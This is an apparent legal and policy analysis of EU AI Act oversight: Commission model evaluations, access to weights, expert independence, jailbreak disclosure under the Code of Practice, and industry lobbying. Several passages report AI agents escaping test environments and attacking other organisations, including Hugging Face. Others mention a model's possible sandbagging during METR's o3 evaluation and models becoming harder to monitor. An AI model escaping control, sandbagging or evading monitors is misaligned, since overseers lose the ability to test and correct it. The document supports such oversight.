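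If the paper includes the full prompts, the company has a much better case for a longer delay, because those prompts might still work on other companies' models. The case is even stronger if the company has published the model's weights, since it can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. The exception could last indefinitely for the prompts in such a paper.

Other developers also need to know about the jailbreak. The Code's preamble encourages but does not oblige companies to share information about systemic risks, with proper protection. The AI Office can also pass on a warning itself, and signatories must take relevant information from the AI Office into account when they identify risks.

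**In a Commission evaluation**, experts appointed by the Commission report their findings to it, subject to the duty of secrecy in Article 78. They have no equivalent of the 30-day rule, so the Commission controls publication. The company may not know about a finding at first, because the Commission can require the company to switch off any logging of the test.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, the European Commission can order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, where there is a risk of serious damage to health. It needs at least preliminary grounds to find that the company has broken the Act. Failing to assess or mitigate the risk properly would prove a breach, but a dangerous answer from the model would not be enough on its own.

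If the case moves towards a fine, the Commission gives the company the documents mentioned in its preliminary findings, with confidential parts redacted. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts get fuller access, and they may not share the contents with the company. The Commission could warn the public that the model's safeguards had failed, without publishing the transcripts.

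### Does secrecy protect the public or the company?

Nobody can withdraw a dangerous result once it is published, which is the main reason to restrict it. A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software can usually wait to publish until the maker has fixed it and most users have installed the update. Some models can't be fixed this way, and a technique that works against one model may also work against another. Even an attacker who learns only that one model is unusually helpful with weapons knows which model to try.

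However, most of what the public needs to know isn't dangerous. People can judge a company's safety claims from the severity of the problem, how often the safeguards failed, and whether the company has fixed them. The exact prompts and answers add little. Secrecy helps only until someone else finds the same weakness, which may not take long, as Longpre and colleagues' examples of outsiders getting past safeguards with uncommon languages suggest. It is fair to worry that even revealing that a weakness exists could be harmful, but if the model runs only on the company's servers, this justifies withholding the news only until the weakness is fixed.

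There is also a strong case that secrecy shields companies from scrutiny, because the company that decides whether a finding is too dangerous to publish is the one the finding would embarrass. Charnock and colleagues list reputational damage among the risks of giving outsiders deeper access, but such damage harms the company without endangering the public. They also argue that lasting outside access to the same model makes it harder for developers to report only their best test runs. That benefit shrinks if outsiders can't publish what they find.

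In *Secrecy Without Oversight* (2025), Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, argued that Article 78 makes the problem worse. He thought companies could claim trade secrecy with little evidence, leaving authorities to fight for access while enforcement was delayed. He proposed giving companies 30 days to justify such a claim. If they failed, the authority would automatically get the material in a secure setting.

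Gauci also distinguished public disclosure from confidential disclosure to a regulator. Fear of competitors is a reason to limit public disclosure, but rarely a reason to withhold information from a regulator. He cited *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a February 2025 case about an automated credit score. On his account, the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority or court, not the company holding the information, must decide whether trade secrecy justifies withholding it. The case concerned data protection law, so it supports his view of the AI Act only by analogy.

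For signatories, Measure 7.7 already requires the confidential disclosure that Gauci wanted. The European Commission's July 2026 regulation, published a year after his article, also addresses part of his complaint. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, the Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify each claim of confidentiality. If the company misses it, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The Commission can also disclose confidential information if there is an overriding interest in doing so, after giving the company a week to object.

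But confidential disclosure protects the public only if officials understand and act on what they receive, and the AI Office's safety team is small. It also doesn't help a researcher who can't publish a paper, because the AI Office may have the finding without knowing that the company is blocking publication. A rule could require companies to notify the AI Office whenever they delay a paper for more than 30 business days, with their reasons and a date for reviewing the decision. These notices wouldn't reveal dangerous information to the public. The European Commission says the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first chance to add such a rule should come by July 2027.

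## What can evaluators appointed by the Commission demand?

Experts appointed by the Commission can get as much access to a model as the company's own employees have, including access to its weights. The Commission, not the experts, must request this access under Article 92 of the AI Act, and the company must provide it or risk a fine. By December 2026, the Commission had sent companies written questions, but there was no public sign that it had used Article 92.

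### From a suspicion to an evaluation

Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. The Commission can then decide whether to use its investigative powers, which it can also use without an alert.

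Under Article 91, the Commission can require a company to hand over documents and any other information needed to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify the information it wants and set a deadline. It must also warn that an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine.

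If the answers are not enough to judge whether the company complies, the AI Office may evaluate the model under Article 92. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, but only if the model is classed as having systemic risk. Article 92 does not require the AI Office to ask for information before this second kind of evaluation. In both cases the AI Office must consult the AI Board but does not need its consent. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards before asking for access.

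CCIA Europe, a trade association of computer, communications and internet firms, argued in its response, *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), that the Commission should ask for access only as a last resort. Article 92 comes close to this for compliance checks, which it allows only when the documents are insufficient, but it sets no such condition for investigations of systemic risk.

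### The cost of refusing

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company for failing to provide access without having to prove that the model is dangerous or that the company tested it badly. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million.

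A single fine may not persuade a rich company to open its model quickly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked for clear rules on periodic penalty payments in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026). These payments grow for as long as a company refuses to comply. The draft mentioned them without giving grounds, a procedure or a maximum. The final regulation doesn't give these either, so it is doubtful whether the Commission could impose such payments.

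The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for access, restarts this period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time spent in court. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year.

### What the company has to open up

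Article 92 mentions only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The details are in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

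The Commission must issue a formal decision that specifies the access it wants, the conditions and the deadline. The European Commission can ask for:

- access through an API, or internal access at the company
- the source code
- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while someone is using the model
- every level of access that the company's employees have.

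The list is not exhaustive. The decision can also set minimum technical requirements, and the company must not keep constraints that materially impede the evaluation. For example, if a test needs 200,000 answers and the company's system allows 1,000 a day, the test would take 200 days, so the company would have to raise the limit.

Under the Code, the company first judges what access is adequate, whereas the Commission makes that judgement under Article 92. The Commission can demand access at least as deep as AL3, the deepest of the three levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed. The main constraint is that the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, so the Commission could hardly demand a model's weights just to check whether the company had published a summary of its training data.

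The clause on employees' access was one of the most disputed parts of the draft. CCIA Europe called it "a dangerous precedent" and wanted API access to be the preferred method. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that the standard would vary from company to company and instead proposed access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives", according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026).

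The point about variation is fairly weak. Companies organise their staff differently, but any company that trains a model has somebody who can access its weights, so the highest level of access will usually be similar. AI & Partners had a better argument about legal remedies, because the draft gave companies no way to contest the terms before they had to comply, and the final regulation doesn't either. A company can ask for more time and challenge the decision in the EU courts, but a court case does not automatically suspend the decision.

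Safety organisations had good reason to want the longer list. Uuk cited METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, for which METR had warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". This is good evidence that limited access leaves gaps, but weaker evidence that access to the weights would close them, since nobody has published a trial in which outsiders had such deep access to a closed model.

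Uuk also wanted the regulation to name the versions of the model with and without safety mitigations. The final text names neither, but if any employee can use a version without mitigations (a "helpful-only" version), the clause on employees' access should cover it. It's less clear whether a company that has no such version must make one. Evaluators with access to the weights and enough computing power might be able to make one themselves.

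The regulation also sets no minimum length for an evaluation. Uuk had asked for periods that reflected the model's complexity and risk, with more time when the experts needed it. The Commission can give its experts as much time as it likes, but if it rushes them, they can't cite any equivalent of the Code's 20 business days.

### Switching off the logs

The Commission may require the company to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Uuk supported this because a company that could watch the tests might adapt the model to them.

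CCIA Europe wanted the provision deleted. It argued that logs are part of the cybersecurity that Article 55 requires, and that data protection or financial regulators may also require them. It suggested running the tests in a controlled environment with logging left on.

Both arguments have some merit, and some record is essential if a test goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a model had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Investigators would struggle to reconstruct such an event without logs.

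A sensible compromise, as with evaluations under the Code, is for the company to log connections but not content, while the Commission keeps its own full record. The regulation allows this because the Commission can switch off logs only to the extent necessary.

### Who does the testing

The AI Office can run an evaluation with its own staff, but it has few of them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. The Commission can appoint independent experts in several ways:

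- It can publish a call for expressions of interest with selection criteria, and pick from the applicants.
- It can use such a call to set up a standing list, then appoint people from the list without a new selection.
- It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly.
- It can use a procurement procedure under the EU's financial rules.

Experts must meet Article 68's criteria for members of the scientific panel, including relevant expertise and independence from every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The Code's definition requires independence only from the company concerned and its affiliates. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources, and any previous evaluations for the Commission. It must also consider contracts with any provider over at least the past 12 months.

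Suppose a researcher tested a model for OpenAI under contract in June 2026, and the Commission wants her to evaluate an Anthropic model in December. The regulation requires the Commission to take the OpenAI contract into account, even though OpenAI is not under evaluation, but the Commission can still appoint her.

This flexibility is sensible because few people have the skills, and a strict ban on recent contracts could exclude many of those who know the work best. For example, the scientific panel includes Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, which tested OpenAI's o1 model before release.

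Uuk recognised the shortage, but thought the draft's criteria were weaker than those of comparable EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency considers experts' employment in the industry over the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare their interests over the past five. He proposed letting people come straight from AI companies until 2 August 2028. After that date, a conflict of interest with any provider in the past 12 months would automatically exclude a candidate. He also wanted to ban experts from working for a provider for 12 months after an appointment, in case they wrote favourable reports to win a job.

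The final regulation has no such ban, which leaves a gap. An expert could evaluate a company's model in March and join the company in April. The Commission can end an appointment if a material change seriously calls the expert's independence into doubt, but it cannot use this power after the appointment has ended.

#### Secrecy and objections

The experts must keep what they learn confidential under Article 78 of the Act and Article 339 of the EU's founding treaty, which still binds them after their work ends. They must also commit to maintaining appropriate security. The Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them, but CCIA Europe wanted adequate security to be a strict condition of appointment. CCIA Europe also asked that experts delete data at the end of their contracts. The final text comes close to this by applying Article 78(2), which requires them to delete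 data they no longer need.

A company can object to an expert by submitting "reasoned observations" that the expert fails the criteria, but this doesn't halt the evaluation. The Commission may dismiss the expert on this basis only if the submission "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails them. That is a strict standard, but a looser one might let companies delay every evaluation by objecting to the evaluators.

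CCIA Europe also warned that one expert might evaluate several competitors and leak secrets from one to another. The final text requires the Commission to consider an expert's earlier appointments but does not limit them. The association also objected to appointing members of the scientific panel as evaluators, arguing that the Act gives the panel no such task. That argument fails because Article 92 expressly allows these appointments. But a member who wrote an alert would have a conflict of interest in testing whether it was right. The Commission can easily avoid this by choosing a different member.

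### Keeping a model off the market

The Commission can order urgent interim measures only before it opens proceedings for a fine. This power covers risks to health, safety and other public interests under the Act.

CCIA Europe argued that this goes beyond the AI Act, which in its view gives such powers only over AI systems, not models. An implementing regulation cannot add powers that the Act does not contain. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it does not mention interim measures. CCIA Europe's argument is therefore serious, and a company that received an interim order would probably challenge it in court. The association also warned that an order might be unworkable for an open model, because nobody can recall downloaded copies of the weights.

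Uuk asked the Commission to confirm that the power covers models already on the market, and to allow interim measures after proceedings have begun. It seems arbitrary that the Commission can act urgently before it opens a case but not after. The final text left the provision unchanged.

### What the consultation changed

The Commission published the draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. The table compares the two texts, using PPC Land's description of the draft, Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* and the consultation responses.

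| Subject | Draft of March 2026 | Final text of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logging of the Commission's access | The company may have to disable and remove it | The company may have to disable it |
| Experts' past contracts | 12 months | At least 12 months |
| Experts' declarations of interest | Not required | Required |
| Company's objections to an expert | No formal right | Reasoned observations |
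| Sharing live data through an API | The Commission decides the method | The Commission still decides, but may invite the company to propose another |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
| Length of the answer | 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence | 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | By a formal decision, with no express time limit |
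| Publication of evaluation results | No provision | No provision |

Industry won some procedural protection, though CCIA Europe had wanted at least four weeks for replies and up to two months in complex cases. Industry did not get the employee-access clause or the interim measures removed. The rules kept the broad access that the Future of Life Institute supported and added the declarations of interest it wanted.

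Uuk asked for a duty to publish summaries of the results and a formal way for civil society and independent researchers to submit evidence, but got neither. He also wanted to protect the identity of companies that complain about the provider of a model they build on, since the provider could retaliate by cutting off their access. The final regulation protects confidential information in general but does not mention complainants' identities.

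The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) welcomed the draft as a well-structured framework and made only targeted comments. A search in late 2026 found no response from a rights group, perhaps because a regulation about deadlines and access to files offers little to organisations that work on discrimination or privacy.

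### The scientific panel

The panel has 60 members, who serve for two years. Its remit includes systemic risks, model classification and evaluation methods, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* adds that members' terms are renewable, that they act in a personal capacity, and that no country may have more than three nationals on the panel. Its members include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, two of the chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter.

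Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford and one of the 60 experts, also became the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, as Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reported. His job includes supporting the testing and evaluation of models.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called the panel together on 9 October to discuss incidents in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, she mentioned incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at independent evaluation organisations. The panel held its second regular meeting, its first in person, on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. No qualified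 alert appears to have become public.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026, on the 29th according to Mondaq and on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The 24th is more likely to be right, since Mätzler's firm represents providers and Wright's summary gives the same date.

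One set of questions covered safety and security, including independent external evaluations and monitoring of models after release, so the AI Office is already checking the two kinds of outside access in the Code. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". Under the separate rules for AI systems, companies need not answer a simple request, as Mondaq explains. But the requests to model providers are based on Article 91, and ignoring one can lead to a fine.

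The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified OpenAI and Anthropic among them. Both had admitted that their models attacked other organisations during tests. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, officials said both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public.

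According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission later asked the two companies for more information: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. If that is correct, the Commission had not yet used Article 92 against either company.

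In an open letter that Uuk described in the newsletter, three non-profits (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) urged EU leaders to follow up the questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results. Article 92 could help with this, because an evaluator with enough access can repeat a company's test and compare the scores.

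### Models that are not on the market

The Act excludes models still in research and development, which could severely limit Article 92. A company could argue that the Commission has no right to test a model due for release next month, however dangerous. The Commission's power to evaluate models before release is far from settled, although Stan (2026) described it as having that power in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

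According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told journalists that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested another theory, that the incidents could show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The first theory would let the Commission act only after something had gone wrong. The second would reach further but is harder to reconcile with the exclusion for research. The EU courts may have to decide between them.

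### Models with restricted release

The EU got its best-known access to a restricted model through negotiation. Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026 and limited it to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), the company offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May. Months of argument followed over its type and scope.

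The US government restricted foreign access to Mythos, and Anthropic told the Commission that it needed US permission to share the model, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, but the agency did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Mint reported that the EU already had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May. ENISA also received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before Mythos 5, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

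None of this appears to have been an evaluation under Article 92. The Commission had no power to demand access until August, and ENISA is separate from the AI Office. The exclusion of Mythos 5.1 is the closest to a refusal on record, but there is no sign that the Commission formally requested that version.

The regulation makes no exception for a foreign government's ban on sharing a model, so a formal request could leave an American company choosing between a European fine and breaking American law. The Commission can extend a deadline while the two governments talk. It could also send its experts to test the model on the company's premises, although a ban on foreign access might cover that too. Supplying a model to a few European customers can amount to placing it on the market, so a limited release does not by itself exempt it.

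### Outside researchers cannot apply

Article 92 gives researchers no right to request an evaluation or to take part in one. A university group that suspects that a model has hidden dangerous abilities cannot ask the Commission for the model's weights. The group's members can respond if the Commission publishes a call for experts, but the Commission decides which model they test and what they may publish.

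The AI Office's new reporting tools do not fill this gap. Help Net Security explains that the public complaints tool excludes the duties of general-purpose model providers. The whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider, such as employees and contractors. Companies that build on another company's model can complain about its provider under Article 89, and the Commission must hear them before closing a case they started. An independent researcher can still write to the AI Office or a member of the scientific panel, but neither Article 92 nor the July regulation requires a reply.

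## Why did industry oppose compulsory outside evaluation, and what changed in the drafts?

Industry mainly objected that the AI Act lets a company choose between testing by its own staff and by outsiders, and that a code meant to explain the Act could not remove this choice. Companies also argued that there were too few qualified evaluators and that deep access would expose their secrets. The drafters moved towards industry's position on several points, especially access after release, but every version kept a duty to involve outsiders before release.

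### The clauses in four texts

The independent experts who wrote the Code published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and the final text followed on 10 July 2025. The Decoder reported that Sub-Measure 17.1 of the November draft committed signatories to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The sub-measure gave the AI Office and third-party evaluators as examples of testers but did not define "sufficient".

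The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) specified much more precisely when a company needed an outside assessor. Under Measure 16.1, a company needed one for a systemic risk if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. A company that searched in good faith and found no assessor could rely on its own assessment and explain this in its Model Report.

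Measure 16.2 covered released models. Companies with closed models had to set up a safe harbour and give outside assessors "secure and non-restrictive access". The draft also suggested indicators of compliance, such as access within 30 days of a formal request and freedom to publish after a 60-day notification period.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped all the indicators. Measure II.11.1 covered outside assessment before release, Measure II.11.2 covered it after release, and Measure II.4.11 covered evaluators' access and qualifications. The March column below relies partly on Microsoft's description of these measures in its critical response, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

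| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty before release | "Sufficient" independent expert testing | Qualified outside assessors for each risk that meets either condition | Compulsory outside assessment | Independent external evaluators for each systemic risk |
| Exemptions | None in Sub-Measure 17.1 | Neither condition applies, or a search fails | Companies take "safe originator models" into account in their risk analysis | The model is similarly safe or safer, or a search fails |
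| Access | Depth not set in Sub-Measure 17.1 | Sufficient access, information, time and resources, including grey-box and white-box access | Emphasis on grey-box or white-box access, data and computing power | Adequate access, including, as appropriate, activations, gradients and logits |
| Testing after release | A separate measure, to which few respondents objected | Safe harbour and "non-restrictive" access for closed models | Compulsory outside assessment | Free access for an adequate number of evaluators, with a promise not to retaliate |

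The "safe originator models" of the March draft seem to be forerunners of the reference models in the final Code.

Two ideas in the December draft were later dropped. Under the first, a company's lack of expertise would have been enough by itself to trigger the duty. Under the second, the AI Office would have recognised certain assessors, and a company that chose one would not have had to justify its choice.

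### Who wrote the industry papers?

The German lobby register, which publishes papers that lobbyists send to the federal government and parliament, is a good source for the companies' arguments. Companies probably lobbied in Berlin about an EU code because member states sit on the AI Board, which had to assess the Code.

Most of these papers don't name their author, so readers need the register entries to tell who filed them. According to Microsoft's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), the company's German subsidiary sent the economy ministry two papers on outside assessment: *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* (2025) on 10 February and its response to the March draft on 8 April.

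Google's entry is *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). On 17 February, Google Germany sent the finance ministry a *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* (2025) and sent members of the Bundestag a one-page document in German, *AI Act Code of Practice* (2025).

Eight days later, Google Germany sent the digital ministry the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* (2025), a joint paper, marked "confidential", by several model providers. The paper doesn't name the companies and says it may not fully express each one's views. It is good evidence of what a group of providers wanted, but it doesn't show whether any particular company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, agreed.

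The register also covers supporters of compulsory outside evaluation. The stated aim of the Future of Life Institute's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025) is to make testing by qualified, independent third parties compulsory.

### Does the Act leave the choice to the company?

Microsoft stated the legal argument most clearly in its April paper. The company noted that the Act doesn't prescribe who tests a model, and argued that recital 114 "explicitly allows providers to choose internal or external testing as appropriate".

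CCIA Europe also complained in *EU’s GPAI Code* (2024), published on the day of the second draft, that the drafters had revived mandatory third-party assessment after legislators had explicitly rejected it. In May 2025, ten associations signed *Putting Simplification into Action* (2025), which also treated compulsory third-party involvement as outside the Act's scope. The signatories included CCIA Europe, the Business Software Alliance and DOT Europe, which represents internet companies.

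The word "choose" is Microsoft's. Recital 114 allows both kinds of testing "as appropriate" but doesn't specify who decides.

The drafters also relied on recital 114. In their notes to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they said they had set out when outside assessment was appropriate and when it was unnecessary, in line with their interpretation of the recital. On this view, the Code can define what "as appropriate" means.

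Both readings are possible. Industry can fairly point out that legislators could have written "external" into Article 55 and didn't. But a recital can neither give companies a legal right to test only in-house nor oblige them to hire outsiders. Microsoft made a similar point in its February paper, objecting that the draft's copyright section conflated recitals with enforceable obligations.

The binding text is therefore a better guide. Article 55 requires evaluations to use state-of-the-art protocols and tools. If experts come to consider independent checks part of a state-of-the-art evaluation, internal testing alone may not be enough for the most dangerous models. A company could answer that "state of the art" describes the protocols and tools, not the people who use them. The wording strongly supports that answer, so claiming that Article 55 already requires outside evaluators would be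 risky.

The argument from history is harder to check because CCIA Europe's statement did not cite a rejected text and the final negotiations on general-purpose models took place in private. Even if legislators did reject a compulsory rule, they may only have decided against imposing one on every provider by law. It doesn't follow that they wanted to keep such a commitment out of a code, especially as they left external testing in the recital.

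So industry was right about the Act, but that didn't settle what the Code could ask of companies that chose to sign it.

### How voluntary is the Code?

Companies don't have to sign the code, since they can demonstrate compliance in another way. This answers much of industry's legal complaint, because an optional way to comply can include more than the legal minimum.

It is less convincing as a description of the companies' real choice. The Commission has promised signatories more trust and may count their commitments in their favour when setting fines. Companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information. Companies also appear unable to sign the safety chapter without Appendix 3.5, so one that accepts everything except outside evaluation has to give up the benefits of the whole chapter.

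Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, thought that refusing to sign the Code would have considerable consequences. They wrote that a non-signatory must show that its own methods are equally effective. This somewhat overstates the law, which requires only "adequate" alternative means. They also predicted that American judges would treat a failure to implement the Code as negligence and award punitive damages, but cited no case.

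The Commission can also give an approved code "general validity" throughout the EU. The Decoder read this as a way to make the outside tests legally binding. On a narrower reading, the Code would still be a way to demonstrate compliance, but the only accepted one. Either way, a company could no longer offer internal testing as an alternative, and the argument that nobody has to sign would be much weaker.

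This ambiguity goes back to the origin of codes of practice for these models, which apparently came from a November 2023 paper. In it, the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed untested legal rules for the most general models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead.

### Too few evaluators and immature standards

Microsoft's April paper also argued that the science of evaluation was new, that few outside experts could assess systemic risks at the model level, and that nobody had finished developing criteria for judging whether an outside test was valid. It concluded that a compulsory rule would use up limited safety resources without a clear benefit. Google's summary warned of bottlenecks. If the only suitable biosecurity group were busy for six weeks, for instance, a release might have to wait that long.

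The small number of established evaluators suggests the shortage was real. But the December draft already let a company release its model if it searched for an evaluator and found none, and the final Code does too. This exemption keeps a release from being delayed indefinitely, though the company must still put effort into the search and wait for any evaluator it finds to finish.

The point about immature standards is weaker, because it applies just as much to a company's own tests and makes a second opinion more useful. Microsoft had a better argument, warning that fixed qualification criteria, such as a PhD, could exclude good assessors before anyone had evidence that the criteria mattered. Someone who is very good at finding jailbreaks may well have no doctorate. The final Code still mentions a relevant PhD, but only as one of several indications of competence.

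Nemitz and Oueslati suspected that such claims were a familiar tactic, in which companies call a rule unworkable and then comply with it. Their example was Google, which once said it could not handle removal requests under the EU's right to erasure and now deals with hundreds of thousands a year. This is a reason for some scepticism, but while Google could hire staff to process requests, it can't quickly create experienced evaluators who are independent of it.

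Some of the lobbying also exaggerated what the drafts required. Google's page for the Bundestag objected to compulsory third-party assessments at every step of development. Google may have had in mind Commitment 16 of the December draft, which mentioned outside assessments throughout a model's life, "as appropriate". But the commitment's measures applied only before and after release, and the duty before release covered only some risks.

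In the first consultation, providers also worried that outside assessment might become a system of prior approval. According to their notes, the drafters responded by requiring the results only with the Model Report at release and by letting companies disagree with the assessors. Under this arrangement, an outside assessor could delay a release but not forbid it.

### Secrets and security

The firmest objections in the industry papers concerned access. The joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* described grey-box, white-box and "non-restrictive" access as a "red line". The providers feared that such access would expose intellectual property and conflict with the draft's own security rules. They wanted to limit outsiders to API-based methods. CCIA Europe also warned that the draft endangered trade secrets and that some of its measures threatened model security.

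These risks are real, particularly where an evaluator could copy a model's weights. But the joint paper left out important qualifications in Measure 16.2, which required access to be secure as well as non-restrictive and made it subject to rules of engagement, safeguards against misuse and the confidentiality of the model. The drafters were partly to blame, because they used the word "non-restrictive" for access that came with so many restrictions.

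In a more measured paper in February, Microsoft pointed out that companies normally gave access to a few chosen assessors, under strict security and confidentiality conditions, and that "non-restrictive" access went far beyond this practice. That was probably a fair description of the industry at the time, but the companies had established the practice themselves.

The joint paper also asked that assessors not be able to publish results, arguing that publication could discourage companies from cooperating. That concern has little to do with security, since an evaluator can report that a model failed a test without revealing secrets or jailbreaks. The argument makes more sense for voluntary testing, where a company can stop inviting the evaluator, than under a compulsory scheme, where the company still has to find one.

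### What the companies wanted instead

None of the industry papers opposed outside evaluation as such. In their joint paper, the providers wanted it to be optional, with the Code encouraging it only when both conditions in Measure 16.1 applied. In the December draft, one condition was enough.

Replacing "or" with "and" would have made both conditions necessary, and the largest companies, which build the most capable models, would rarely have met both except when a test required classified information. Suppose a company with fifty biologists builds a model that is much better than any other at designing viruses. The December draft would have required the company to find an outside assessor because the model posed an additional risk. The providers' version would not even have encouraged this, since the company's own staff had enough expertise.

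The proposal also treated outside evaluation as a way to fill gaps in expertise, but a company that fills those gaps itself, for example by hiring more biologists, still has a financial interest in the result.

In April, Microsoft proposed a similar rule with a third condition, that the company could find a qualified assessor. As alternatives to deep access, it suggested letting outsiders contribute to a company's own tests, report vulnerabilities under a disclosure policy or take part in bug bounties. These methods can find problems, but the company would decide what outsiders saw. Google's summary is harder to interpret because the company opposed mandatory third-party assessments but recommended "independent testing" without explaining the difference.

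### Which requests match the final text?

| Request | Final Code |
|---|---|
| Remove "non-restrictive" access after release (Microsoft and the joint paper) | The phrase is gone, and the company selects evaluators by its own published criteria |
| Re-evaluate after material changes, not every six months (joint paper) | Six-monthly updates for the most capable models, but not if nothing relevant has changed |
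| Take large-scale discrimination off the list of compulsory risks (joint paper) | It is only an example for the open-ended search |
| Make outside evaluation before release optional (Microsoft and the joint paper) | It remains compulsory for signatories, with exemptions |
| Limit outsiders to API-based access (joint paper) | Evaluators before release may get activations, gradients and logits, as appropriate |
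| Explain the choice of evaluator only if the AI Office asks (joint paper) | The company must explain it in the Model Report |
| Take harmful manipulation off the list of compulsory risks (Microsoft) | It is still one of the four |

The top three rows match, wholly or partly, and the others don't. But a match doesn't prove that a company caused the change. The drafters received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second, and other submitters may have made the same requests. The drafters may also have noticed on their own that "secure" and "non-restrictive" could conflict.

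The evidence is better for the change from November to December. In their notes, the drafters describe the new version of Measure 16.1 as a direct response to feedback. They list providers' concerns about prior approval, unnecessary burdens and the lack of evaluators, alongside other groups' demands for strict, mandatory testing. Industry's objections clearly helped produce the conditions and the exemption after a failed search, but so did the drafters' wish to keep the duty.

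At least one change favoured researchers. The December draft suggested they might have to wait 60 days to publish, but the final Code normally limits the delay to 30 business days, or about six weeks.

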